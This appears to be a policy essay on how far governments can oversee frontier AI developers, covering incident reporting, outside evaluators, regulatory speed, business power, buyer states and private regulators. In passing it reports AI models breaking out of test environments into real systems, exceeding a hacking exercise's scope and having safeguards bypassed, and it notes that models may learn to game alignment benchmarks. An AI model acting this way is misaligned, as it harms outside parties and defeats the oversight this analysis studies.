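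Even with this access, the evidence did not settle the matter. METR's main estimate was that scores on a broad index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic for loss of control, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark, so an inspector who saw every score would still not know how to interpret them.

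The public cannot debate most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Although this is a good reason to keep the material from competitors, it does little to justify withholding it from officials who are legally bound to secrecy.

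Sometimes a developer does not know everything its own models have done. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search had missed some. Gathering transcripts to share with METR in August exposed the gap, and the company found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. A regulator with the legal power to demand all known incidents would have received an incomplete list in July,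 even from an honest company.

### A disclosure that officials could check

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government beforehand and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards that NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

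Governments could check this discovery far more easily than a claim about misalignment, because an expert who has the method can confirm whether a mathematical weakness exists. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. Both countries have had expert codebreakers for generations, so this success is better evidence of that expertise than of their capacity to oversee AI.

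Explaining the danger proved harder than confirming the flaw. On 2 December, three days before the companies spoke, the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and companies coordinating new statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

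The case is weak evidence that governments will hear about other dangerous discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and they had little to lose by reporting the flaws, since neither had to delay a product. A developer that would have to give up a launch if it reported a finding has much more reason to wait. Both companies say they told the government promptly, but they are not publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long they waited.

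### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

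The break-ins during testing put these provisions in conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

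The Act's wording is awkward to apply to Anthropic's fourth incident. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it looks like testing before release, which is exempt. Anthropic intended to run the test in a simulation rather than as a real-world trial, but the model entered real systems. Even if the exemption does not apply, breaking into a system without doing serious damage may not meet the Act's definition of harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps a little because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

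People who favour a narrow duty can point out that Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which only a tiny fraction came from the four incidents. A duty to report anything suspicious would overwhelm the AI Office with harmless oddities, and might encourage developers to test less or look less closely. The case for a broader duty is that a model that breaks into a stranger's computer does the same damage before its release as after it. Reports that begin at release also come too late to inform the decision to release. A duty limited to unauthorised access to an outsider's system would avoid most of the harmless reports, since Anthropic's search found only four cases that severe.

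On the narrow reading, the Commission knows about the break-ins only because the companies chose to publish them. Until a court or the Commission settles which reading is correct, an analyst should not assume the EU has a complete reporting system.

### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot problems and complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms were often the better choice, because they take less effort from Congress and bring up the problems that voters care about. They therefore disagreed with the many scholars who had taken the shortage of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected oversight.

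The argument assumes that somebody is close enough to notice a problem. A customer whom a bank has cheated can complain to the regulator, but when a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, usually nobody outside the company can notice. Frontier AI therefore needs more patrolling than the theory normally recommends.

Britain's AISI, for example, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. State officials saw this for themselves, but the episode also showed that an inspector can cause the harm it is looking for. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

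Patrols are good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If a model misbehaves in a fifth of runs, 43 runs will almost certainly show it. If it does so once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.999⁴³ ≈ 4%,

and an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. A company whose model runs millions of times a day will come across rare behaviour long before a government does, which is a reason to have alarms as well.

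Whistleblowers are a regulator's most direct source of warnings. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 5% chance of telling a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only four people know, it is 19%. The true chances are probably lower, because colleagues share an employer and often own its shares, so they are unlikely to decide independently. Security measures that limit who knows about a problem can therefore weaken oversight unintentionally. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptographic findings, which was sensible, but it also reduced the number of people who could have told a government if the companies had stayed silent.

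California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Because the EU protection covers only breaches, a narrow reading of the Act's incident-reporting duty could also narrow what employees can safely report. Legal protection also has little effect if the regulator can't tell whether a complaint is serious, since most employees will have only one chance to convince it.

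Outside evaluators combine the two methods. Like a patrol, they look for problems without waiting for a complaint, and officials can use their reports as an alarm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. These terms are better than the earlier ones, but Anthropic granted them and could presumably withdraw them.

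An assessment of state capacity should count METR's knowledge only to the extent that it reaches officials. A government that reads METR's public reports gets the conclusions without most of the best evidence. It could learn much more by requiring developers to give the unredacted versions to its oversight body, or by appointing evaluators who report to it. A state that relies on evaluators invited by the companies has information only as long as the companies keep sharing it, and it may not find out when they stop.

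### When silence means little

A quiet record is reassuring only if somebody would have reported a problem. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem, and that *q* is the chance that such a problem would have come to light by now. If nothing has, the official should revise the estimate to

0.2 × (1 − q) / [0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8].

The chance of a hidden problem falls to about 2% if *q* is 0.9 but only to 18% if *q* is 0.1, so in the second case the official has learned almost nothing from the silence.

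*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) raises the possibility that capable states make *q* smaller. The title refers to ministers in imperial China who controlled which documents reached the emperor and so gained much of his power, although he still made the final decisions. Niu argues that digital administration, in which AI increasingly drafts and filters documents, can similarly keep the public and political leaders from seeing failures.

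To see whether the data fit this idea, Niu studied ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured administrative capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are from 0 to 1. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources, contained any incident for the country that year. The regression compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady yearly trend. It used the previous year's online service score, which left 80 observations.

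| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, alternative (logit) model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents per million people (logged) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

In the main estimate, a country whose online service score rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have any recorded incident the next year. This result is significant only at the 10% level. With ten countries, a 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −2.13 to 0.12, so the same rise in the score is compatible with anything from a 21-point drop in that likelihood to a one-point increase. Online services had no clear link with the rate of incidents.

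Niu interprets this as a threshold effect. Digital administration seems to make it less likely that any failures become public, but does not clearly reduce the number once some do. Niu concludes that the system is not necessarily safer, and that its failures may just be less visible. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that capable governments have fewer failures, but cites two scandals in highly digitised states as reasons to doubt it. In Australia, the automated Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Both caused harm for years before the governments acknowledged it. These cases show that serious failures can go unacknowledged in highly digitised states, but not that this happens more often there than elsewhere.

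The statistical evidence is fragile. The alternative model could use only six countries, because in the other four the database had incidents either every year or never. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so roughly half the annual scores contain no new information. A steady trend cannot account for a sudden change across all countries, such as the surge of interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT. Niu says the estimate for incident rates applies to cases where an incident had already come to light, but it uses all 80 country-years, so it must include years without one.

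The database includes an incident only if journalists or other observers have reported it, and reporting depends on a country's size, its language and how interested its press is in AI. Providing online services is also very different from overseeing AI, and a government that lets people renew passports online does not necessarily have the ability to hide a developer's failures. The study is best read as a reason not to treat a low incident count as a sign of capacity, which would be a mistake even if the study's coefficient were zero.

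An analyst can judge how much an absence of reported problems means by examining how officials learned of the problems that did become public. Four of the main cases from 2026 give a rough picture.

| Problem | Who found it | How officials learned |
|---|---|---|
| A way past Claude Fable's safeguards | Researchers at Amazon | Amazon's report reached the American government |
| Four break-ins during Claude's hacking tests | Anthropic | Anthropic's disclosures, unless it had told some governments privately |
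| Claude Mythos 5 exceeding the scope of a test | AISI | AISI's own testing |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies told the American government, which briefed Britain |

A state body made one of the four discoveries. The sample is too small to estimate *q*, and security agencies may have made discoveries they have not published. The sample is also biased in the states' favour, because it omits problems that nobody has noticed.

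## Adjusting for speed, concentrated private power and national borders

Political scientists developed their measures of capacity by studying tax offices, courts and censuses. In those settings, they could reasonably assume that capacity changes slowly, that a state governs many people who are each far weaker than it is, and that those people are within its borders. Frontier AI fits none of these assumptions well, and an analyst who ignores the differences may rate a state's capacity too high or too low.

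### Whether officials can act in time

Tax systems take decades to build, so an analyst of taxation can treat capacity as a stock that will be much the same next year. AI models change too fast for that. A simple ratio shows whether a state can keep up:

response ratio = time the state needs to act ÷ time between major model releases

If the ratio is above 1, developers will typically have released another major model before the state has dealt with the last one. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the state is fast enough, because someone could misuse a model on the day of its release.

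The time between releases is hard to measure. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts the median gap between large steps at about 3.5 months, or 107 days, counting as large any rise of at least three points on an index of model performance from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The figure is rough because the data start in November 2025 and can contain only a few such steps. It is still better than counting every release, because companies can divide the same progress into more releases. The research group Epoch AI guards against this in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* by smoothing its data between record-setting models. Counting 20 releases a year would give an interval of 18 days and make every ratio in the table almost six times as high.

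| Action | Time | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers (August 2026) | 1,929 days | 18 |
| Claude Fable, from release to the American order | 3 days | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable, from release to the end of the controls | 21 days | 0.2 |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | 0.14 |
| Incident report, New York (from January 2027) | 3 days | 0.03 |
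| Incident report, EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 0.02 to 0.14 |

The EU's ratio of 18 is too high for two reasons. Major advances came less often in 2021 than they do now, so fewer than 18 generations of models went by. The Commission's original proposal also had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament backed duties for developers of these models in June 2023, and counting from then gives a ratio of 11.

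The emergency order was fast only because the Commerce Secretary stretched a statute that Congress had passed in 2018. An analyst should therefore calculate one ratio for creating a power and another for using it. The EU took more than five years to create its power to withdraw a model. Using that power might take only weeks, but nobody knows yet because the Commission has not tried.

Reporting deadlines limit how long the company may take to report an incident, not how long the state takes to act, and they start only when the company knows about the incident. Suppose a developer takes 20 days to notice a problem and 15 to report it. Officials then spend 28 days testing the model and 30 talking to the company and reaching a decision, and the company complies a week later. The total is 100 days and the ratio is 0.93, compared with 0.14 for the reporting deadline alone.

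Hiring is slower still. With the delays assumed earlier (six months for a security clearance and three to become useful), a new evaluator is no help for nine months, or between two and three major steps. An analyst judging whether a state could handle the next model should therefore count only the people it already employs.

Technical standards show how much the speed of regulation varies between states. In May 2023 the EU asked its standards bodies to write detailed standards for the AI Act, and it expected them to finish in 2026 (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 its standards body had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. These tests are clear and were quick to write, but many concern political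 content, and Hadfield and Clark say their effect on the quality of AI systems is unknown.

Rules that are slow to update last longer if they apply to something that changes slowly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since companies change less often. This would also cover models a developer uses only internally.

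### When the state needs the companies

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) explained how business can influence a government without asking for anything. In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Voters blame governments for unemployment, but governments cannot simply order companies to invest, so ministers avoid policies that they expect to discourage investment. Political scientists call this structural power, as distinct from the power that companies get from lobbying.

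Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) found that business influence depends heavily on public attention. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters cared, because politicians left the details to working groups in which managers were the experts. Managers lost more often once an issue became prominent.

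AI has plenty of quiet politics in this sense. Most members of the international committees that write technical standards work for companies that will use them, and outsiders have trouble even reading the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share copies. The dispute over Fable, by contrast, was on front pages within a day. Companies will probably have less influence over such a public decision than over the definition of an adequate test.

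Structural power is harder to observe because it works through what officials decide not to do. In May 2026, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June order on frontier AI. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, reports that he said he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. That worry could affect his decision without any company making a threat. But companies may also have lobbied against the draft, and Trump had opposed AI regulation for other reasons.

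Investment in AI now affects the wider financial system. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks, and it has also warned that the share prices of AI companies look high. The Bank was concerned with financial stability, but its warnings are also relevant to regulating models, because a finance minister asked to support the withdrawal of a leading model would have to consider how this might affect the companies' lenders and shareholders.

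The most direct dependence is military. Maven, a targeting system the software company Palantir supplies to American forces, has reportedly used Claude. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that Anthropic had built Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon, and cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that uses a model for fighting or spying has its own reasons to avoid learning, or publishing, that the model failed.

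Military dependence can also make a government more aggressive towards a developer. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will demand guaranteed access to a model once they cannot do without it, and will look for legal ways to force a company that refuses. But a government can have guaranteed access without exercising oversight. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company, not the Pentagon, wanted limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon's pressure was not a sign of regulatory strength.

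Developers need the state as well, for chips, electricity, permits, government contracts and help in foreign markets. The Cairo Review argues that China controls enough of these to steer its AI companies without seizing them, but that pressing them too hard would drive away the engineers who make the companies useful.

An analyst can correct for dependence by adding the state's own losses to the cost of acting. In the earlier example, a stoppage that cost $500 million was worthwhile if the chance of $100 billion of misuse was above 0.5%. If the stoppage would also disrupt military and public services worth *D*, the condition becomes

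p × r × $100 billion > $500 million + D.

As before, *p* is the chance of the misuse and *r* is the share of the risk that the stoppage removes. If *r* is 1 and *D* is $1.5 billion, *p* must exceed 2%, four times the earlier figure. For each oversight power, the practical question is what the government would lose by using it for a month and how quickly it could switch to another supplier. A ministry that can run its systems on two companies' models has a smaller *D*, so it is freer to shut down either model.

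The Fable order shows that dependence does not stop a government from acting. It is still consistent with dependence having a milder effect, since the first users to regain access to Mythos were American organisations that the government had approved.

The small number of developers also helps regulators, which the literature on business power tends to neglect. Ball argues that frontier development is fairly visible to the law, without a large increase in state capacity, because so few companies do it. The American tax authority has roughly one employee for every 2,000 individual tax returns, while AISI has about 20 technical staff for each of five leading developers. Few companies rent out computing power either, and researchers at one of them, Amazon, found the way past Fable's safeguards.

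Concentration therefore makes the companies easier to find but harder to confront, so an analyst should both raise a state's score for learning about developers and lower its score for compelling them. The advantage in finding developers applies only at the frontier. Open-weight models reach the same ability some months later, and anyone with enough computing power can then run them, so the state again has to monitor a whole population of users.

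### Host states and buyer states

A host state is home to a developer's headquarters, senior staff and much of its computing. A buyer state has customers but no important developer. The older frameworks were built for something like a host state, where officials can physically reach what they regulate, as a tax office can visit a shop or seize its stock.

| What the state wants to do | Host state | Large buyer | Small buyer |
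|---|---|---|---|
| Question staff and inspect premises | Yes, with a legal power | Only at local offices | Rarely |
| Collect a fine | From all the company's assets in the country | From local income | The company may simply leave |
| Stop a release at home | Yes, with a legal power | Yes, by closing its market | Yes, but with little effect on the company |
| Stop a release elsewhere | Yes, through export controls | Only if the company sells one version everywhere | No |
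| Keep access in a dispute | Mostly | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |

Some states are in between. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

The June order showed how exposed buyers are, since even a state with excellent testers can depend on another government for access to the models they test. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic said in its statement on the day that AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. But the company described the order as covering every foreign national, which would include AISI's British evaluators.

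Countries that buy frontier AI have some power over the companies that sell it, because the companies want their customers. In the 2008 financial crisis, the American government got nine large banks to accept public money, including some that did not want it, but HSBC turned down the British government's. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in 2014 that the outcomes differed because the American government could threaten a larger share of its banks' income. Those banks could not do without the United States, while HSBC did much of its business in Asia.

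The same reasoning gives a rough test of a buyer's leverage. Suppose a developer has $10 billion a year left after the direct cost of serving its customers, and complying with a new rule would cost it $500 million a year. The company would comply to keep a market that provides 20% of that income, or $2 billion, but would leave a country that provides 2%, or $200 million. If five such countries adopt the same rule and the company can comply with all of them at once, they are worth $1 billion together, so it stays. Small buyers can gain leverage by copying each other's rules, or those of a larger market.

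A large market gives a government influence over the world's rules only if its officials can make use of it. David Bach and Abraham Newman, who developed this argument in 2007, call this ability regulatory capacity. They mean the expertise to write rules, the coherence to speak for the whole market, and the legal authority to punish violations. In a 2010 article they compared medicines with cosmetics, for which the American and European markets were both huge. The United States had more influence over the rules on medicines because it had the FDA. American regulation of cosmetics was weak, so the EU had more influence there. Analysts should therefore assess capacity industry by industry, and the EU's success with cosmetics or privacy is only weak evidence of its capacity to regulate AI.

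Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect", from a 2012 article and a 2020 book, is the best-known theory of how such rules spread. Companies that must meet strict EU rules often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. They may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect.

| Bradford's condition | How well the EU meets it for frontier AI |
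|---|---|
| A large market | Well, with about 450 million people |
| Regulatory capacity | Strong powers since August 2026, but almost no experience of using them |
| Strict rules | Stricter than American federal law |
| Customers who cannot move away | Well, though a company can decide not to serve them |
| Products that are costly to vary | Well for training and testing a model; poorly for its safeguards, features and release date |

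There is some evidence of the effect in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to publish more about how they test their models, and anyone in the world can read what they publish. California's law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it did not necessarily copy the EU, because several developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily.

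The contrary evidence concerns the last condition in the table. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after it had reached most of the world. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 it refused to sign the code of practice. Both companies found it easy enough to treat Europe differently. Privacy law caused much of the trouble in the first two cases, so those cases are better evidence of what companies can do than of how companies will respond to the AI Act.

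The US government's June order took Fable offline everywhere, the clearest worldwide effect so far of any government's action on a frontier model. It was an extreme case of Bradford's last condition, since Anthropic had no way to offer a version for Americans only.

An analyst should assess a buyer country on what it can obtain in exchange for access to its market, what the host government chooses to share with it, and how well it would cope if the host cut it off. Powers that exist only in the buyer's own laws should count for little if the company could afford to leave its market.

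### Whether the state is the right instrument

Some writers think these difficulties are so serious that governments should not be the main overseers, or should attempt much less. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, describes three constraints on any attempt to control frontier AI development.

The first constraint is verification. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI leaves no comparable trace, since training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like running a weather forecast. The second constraint is self-interest. States comply with agreements when they give up little by doing so, and a lead in AI brings military as well as economic advantages. The third is that voters would not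 support restraint for long, because AI has so many benefits in fields such as medicine and farming.

The argument about verification is strongest for small models. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would use around 140 megawatts with cooling, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Governments can find a site that large, but Koonin is right that they could not tell from outside what it was computing, and that finished models are easy to copy.

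Koonin sees merit in supervising AI companies much as examiners supervise banks, but warns that AI companies could escape supervision more easily. Banks cannot escape because they need charters, deposit insurance and the central bank, whereas an AI company could relocate, spread its operations across several countries or publish its models. Relocation is probably the weakest of these threats, because a developer that left the United States would still need American customers, investors and chips, and would have to persuade its researchers to move. Publishing a model, by contrast, takes minutes, and no government could reverse it.

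He would still require American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them in confidence to a designated public body. His distinction between supervising companies at home and limiting what exists in the world is useful for any assessment, because a state may be able to do the first well and the second hardly at all, and a single score for "control of AI" would hide the difference. He also advises the United States to make leadership in AI a goal in itself. One drawback, which he does not discuss, is that this would make the government more dependent on the companies it supervises.

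Ball would give most of the regulatory work to private bodies. In his plan, a legislature creates a commission that licenses organisations with technical skill and independence from industry. A developer may choose to join one of these bodies, which sets standards, audits the developer every year and certifies it if it passes. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body it finds negligent, and every developer that body certified then loses its protection, so companies would have a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

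Ball's case rests partly on state capacity. Governments adopt new technology slowly, and Congress often underfunds even agencies that both parties support. His example is the export-control bureau, which had outdated computer systems and too little money for its work on AI chips. He also worries that a central regulator would attract lobbying from developers and also from teachers, lawyers, doctors and others whose jobs AI threatens.

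Hadfield and Clark propose a compulsory version. Governments would set the required outcome and make developers buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. For biological weapons, a public expert group might license only testing companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help an amateur make a toxin. The private regulators would compete on cost but not on strictness, because any that missed the required outcome would lose its licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already set out the same three roles for governments, private regulators and the companies they regulate. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

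The compulsory plan could also benefit buyer states. Each country would license whichever private regulators met its own goals, so governments would not have to agree on common rules. Such agreement is slow. An attempt to harmonise medical device regulation began in 1992 and had failed after 20 years. A country with few experts could rely on regulators that a richer country had already examined.

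Legislators have begun to take up these ideas. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such verifiers. A California bill similar to Ball's plan failed.

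The same article objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. This problem is unusually bad in frontier AI because there are so few developers. If five developers divided their business among three private regulators, each regulator would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about 60% of its income. Washington Mutual provided at most 15% of its regulator's revenue, and even that caused concern. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers could not support real competition. Having so few clients would also weaken Ball's main sanction, because a commission would hesitate to revoke a licence if that might expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

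AI Frontiers suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. However, insurers have little data on AI disasters, and the worst disaster could cost more than they own. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for American vaccine and aircraft makers to buy any insurance.

All of these plans still need a capable state. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would have to fund the oversight of private regulators, employ their own experts and be ready to revoke licences. They cite two failures as warnings. Nobody in government formally supervised the credit rating agencies before 2008, and American aviation officials had too little money to check Boeing's work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, another advocate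 of private oversight, likewise argue that some tasks belong to government alone.

Private oversight would reduce the number of public evaluators needed, but not to zero. Suppose that private regulators certify 20 models a year and pass two that they should have failed. If officials retest five of the 20 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the two is

1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 45%.

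Retesting ten raises it to 76%. At the 24 evaluator-weeks per model assumed earlier, ten retests a year would occupy about five evaluators, compared with nine to test all 20. The state would still need the legal right to obtain a model that had already passed, which neither Britain nor the American federal government has today.

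## Combining the dimensions and finding the one that limits oversight

Britain funds AI testing well and employs good evaluators, but it has no legal right to obtain a developer's model. The EU has that right but almost no experience using it. To judge which is better placed to oversee developers, an analyst has to decide how far strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. Any analyst who uses a formula to combine scores is making that decision, even if unknowingly.

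### Three formulas

Suppose an analyst has scored two invented states from 0 to 1 on each dimension.

| | Money | Law | Administration | Information | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.30 |
| State B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.45 |

State A leads on the average, and State B leads on the other two.

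An analyst who averages the dimensions treats them as perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in funding offsets a loss of 0.1 in legal authority, however little authority the state has left. This is sometimes reasonable, since a state can use money to hire evaluators. It fits legal authority poorly, because a larger budget does not give officials the right to demand a model from its developer.

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so State A gets (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/4) = 0.468. It ranks states exactly as Lindvall and Teorell's product of resources would, but keeps the result on the original scale. A high score on one dimension can still make up for a low score on another, but less easily the lower that score falls. Caperna's training course for people who build indices, *Aggregation methods* (2023), gives the example of a country that scores 10 for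 food, 8.6 for drink and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding a point for sanitation raises the geometric mean by 20.4%, while adding one for drink raises it by 4.1%. Either change raises the ordinary average by 4.5%. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 because the old formula had treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains.

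Taking the minimum means that a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another. This suits work in which one failure makes the whole effort fail, as when officials judge a model correctly but cannot make the developer do anything about it. *Constellations of State Fragility v2.0* (Ziaja and Grävingholt, 2022) uses the minimum within each of its three dimensions (authority, capacity and legitimacy). If a state has no battle deaths but a very high murder rate, its murder rate determines its authority score. The paper keeps the three dimensions separate and sorts states into eight groups, such as those that do badly only on capacity. *The return of international war and rising deficits in state legitimacy* (Lorch and Ziaja, 2025) still reports the results this way.

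One drawback of the minimum is that measurement error pulls it down. If a state's true score is 0.5 on all four dimensions, and each measured score can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, its lowest measured score will average 0.44. The minimum also doesn't rise when a state improves only on other dimensions. State A could double the skill of its officials and still score 0.30.

Small changes in the scores can erase or reverse a state's lead. If State A's score for money falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the two averages are equal. If its score for law rises from 0.30 to 0.32, a difference few analysts could defend, State A overtakes State B on the geometric mean. State B's lead on the minimum is safer, because State A would have to raise both law and information above 0.45 to overturn it.

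The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends testing a result by varying the data, the weights and the formula. Suppose each of the eight scores could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely and independent of the others. State A would then have about a 73% chance of keeping its lead on the average. State B would have a 56% chance of keeping its lead on the geometric mean and a 96% chance of keeping it on the minimum.

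The ranking also depends on the weights. The examples so far weight the dimensions equally, which the OECD treats as a value judgement like any other weighting, and one that can hide a lack of evidence about what matters. If law counts for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each, State B leads on the average too, by 0.48 to 0.46.

The geometric mean or the minimum is usually the better measure of capacity for a single oversight task, because the task needs some capacity on every dimension. But the four separate scores are more informative than any combined score, because they show which dimension needs improvement.

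### Why the lowest score may not be the limit

An analyst advising a government needs to know which dimension to improve first. This is often the one with the lowest score, but research on economic growth shows why it may not be. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms, because governments have limited political and administrative capacity to carry them out. They advised finding the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would raise growth the most. This need not be the largest distortion in the economy. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its companies see nothing worth investing in.

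They write the effect of a distortion on welfare as

du/dτ_j = −λ_j + Σ_i λ_i × ∂(gap_i)/∂τ_j.

Here u is the welfare of the average person, τ_j is the size of distortion *j*, such as a tariff, and λ_j is the direct benefit of reducing that distortion slightly. The sum covers the reduction's side effects on other activities, where gap_i is the difference between what activity *i* is worth to society and what it is worth to the people doing it. These side effects can be harmful. For example, cutting the tariff on a component makes the finished product more profitable, and if a tariff already protects that product, the country will make even more of something it should be importing. Since side effects are very hard to predict, Hausmann and colleagues would start with the reforms whose direct benefit looks largest.

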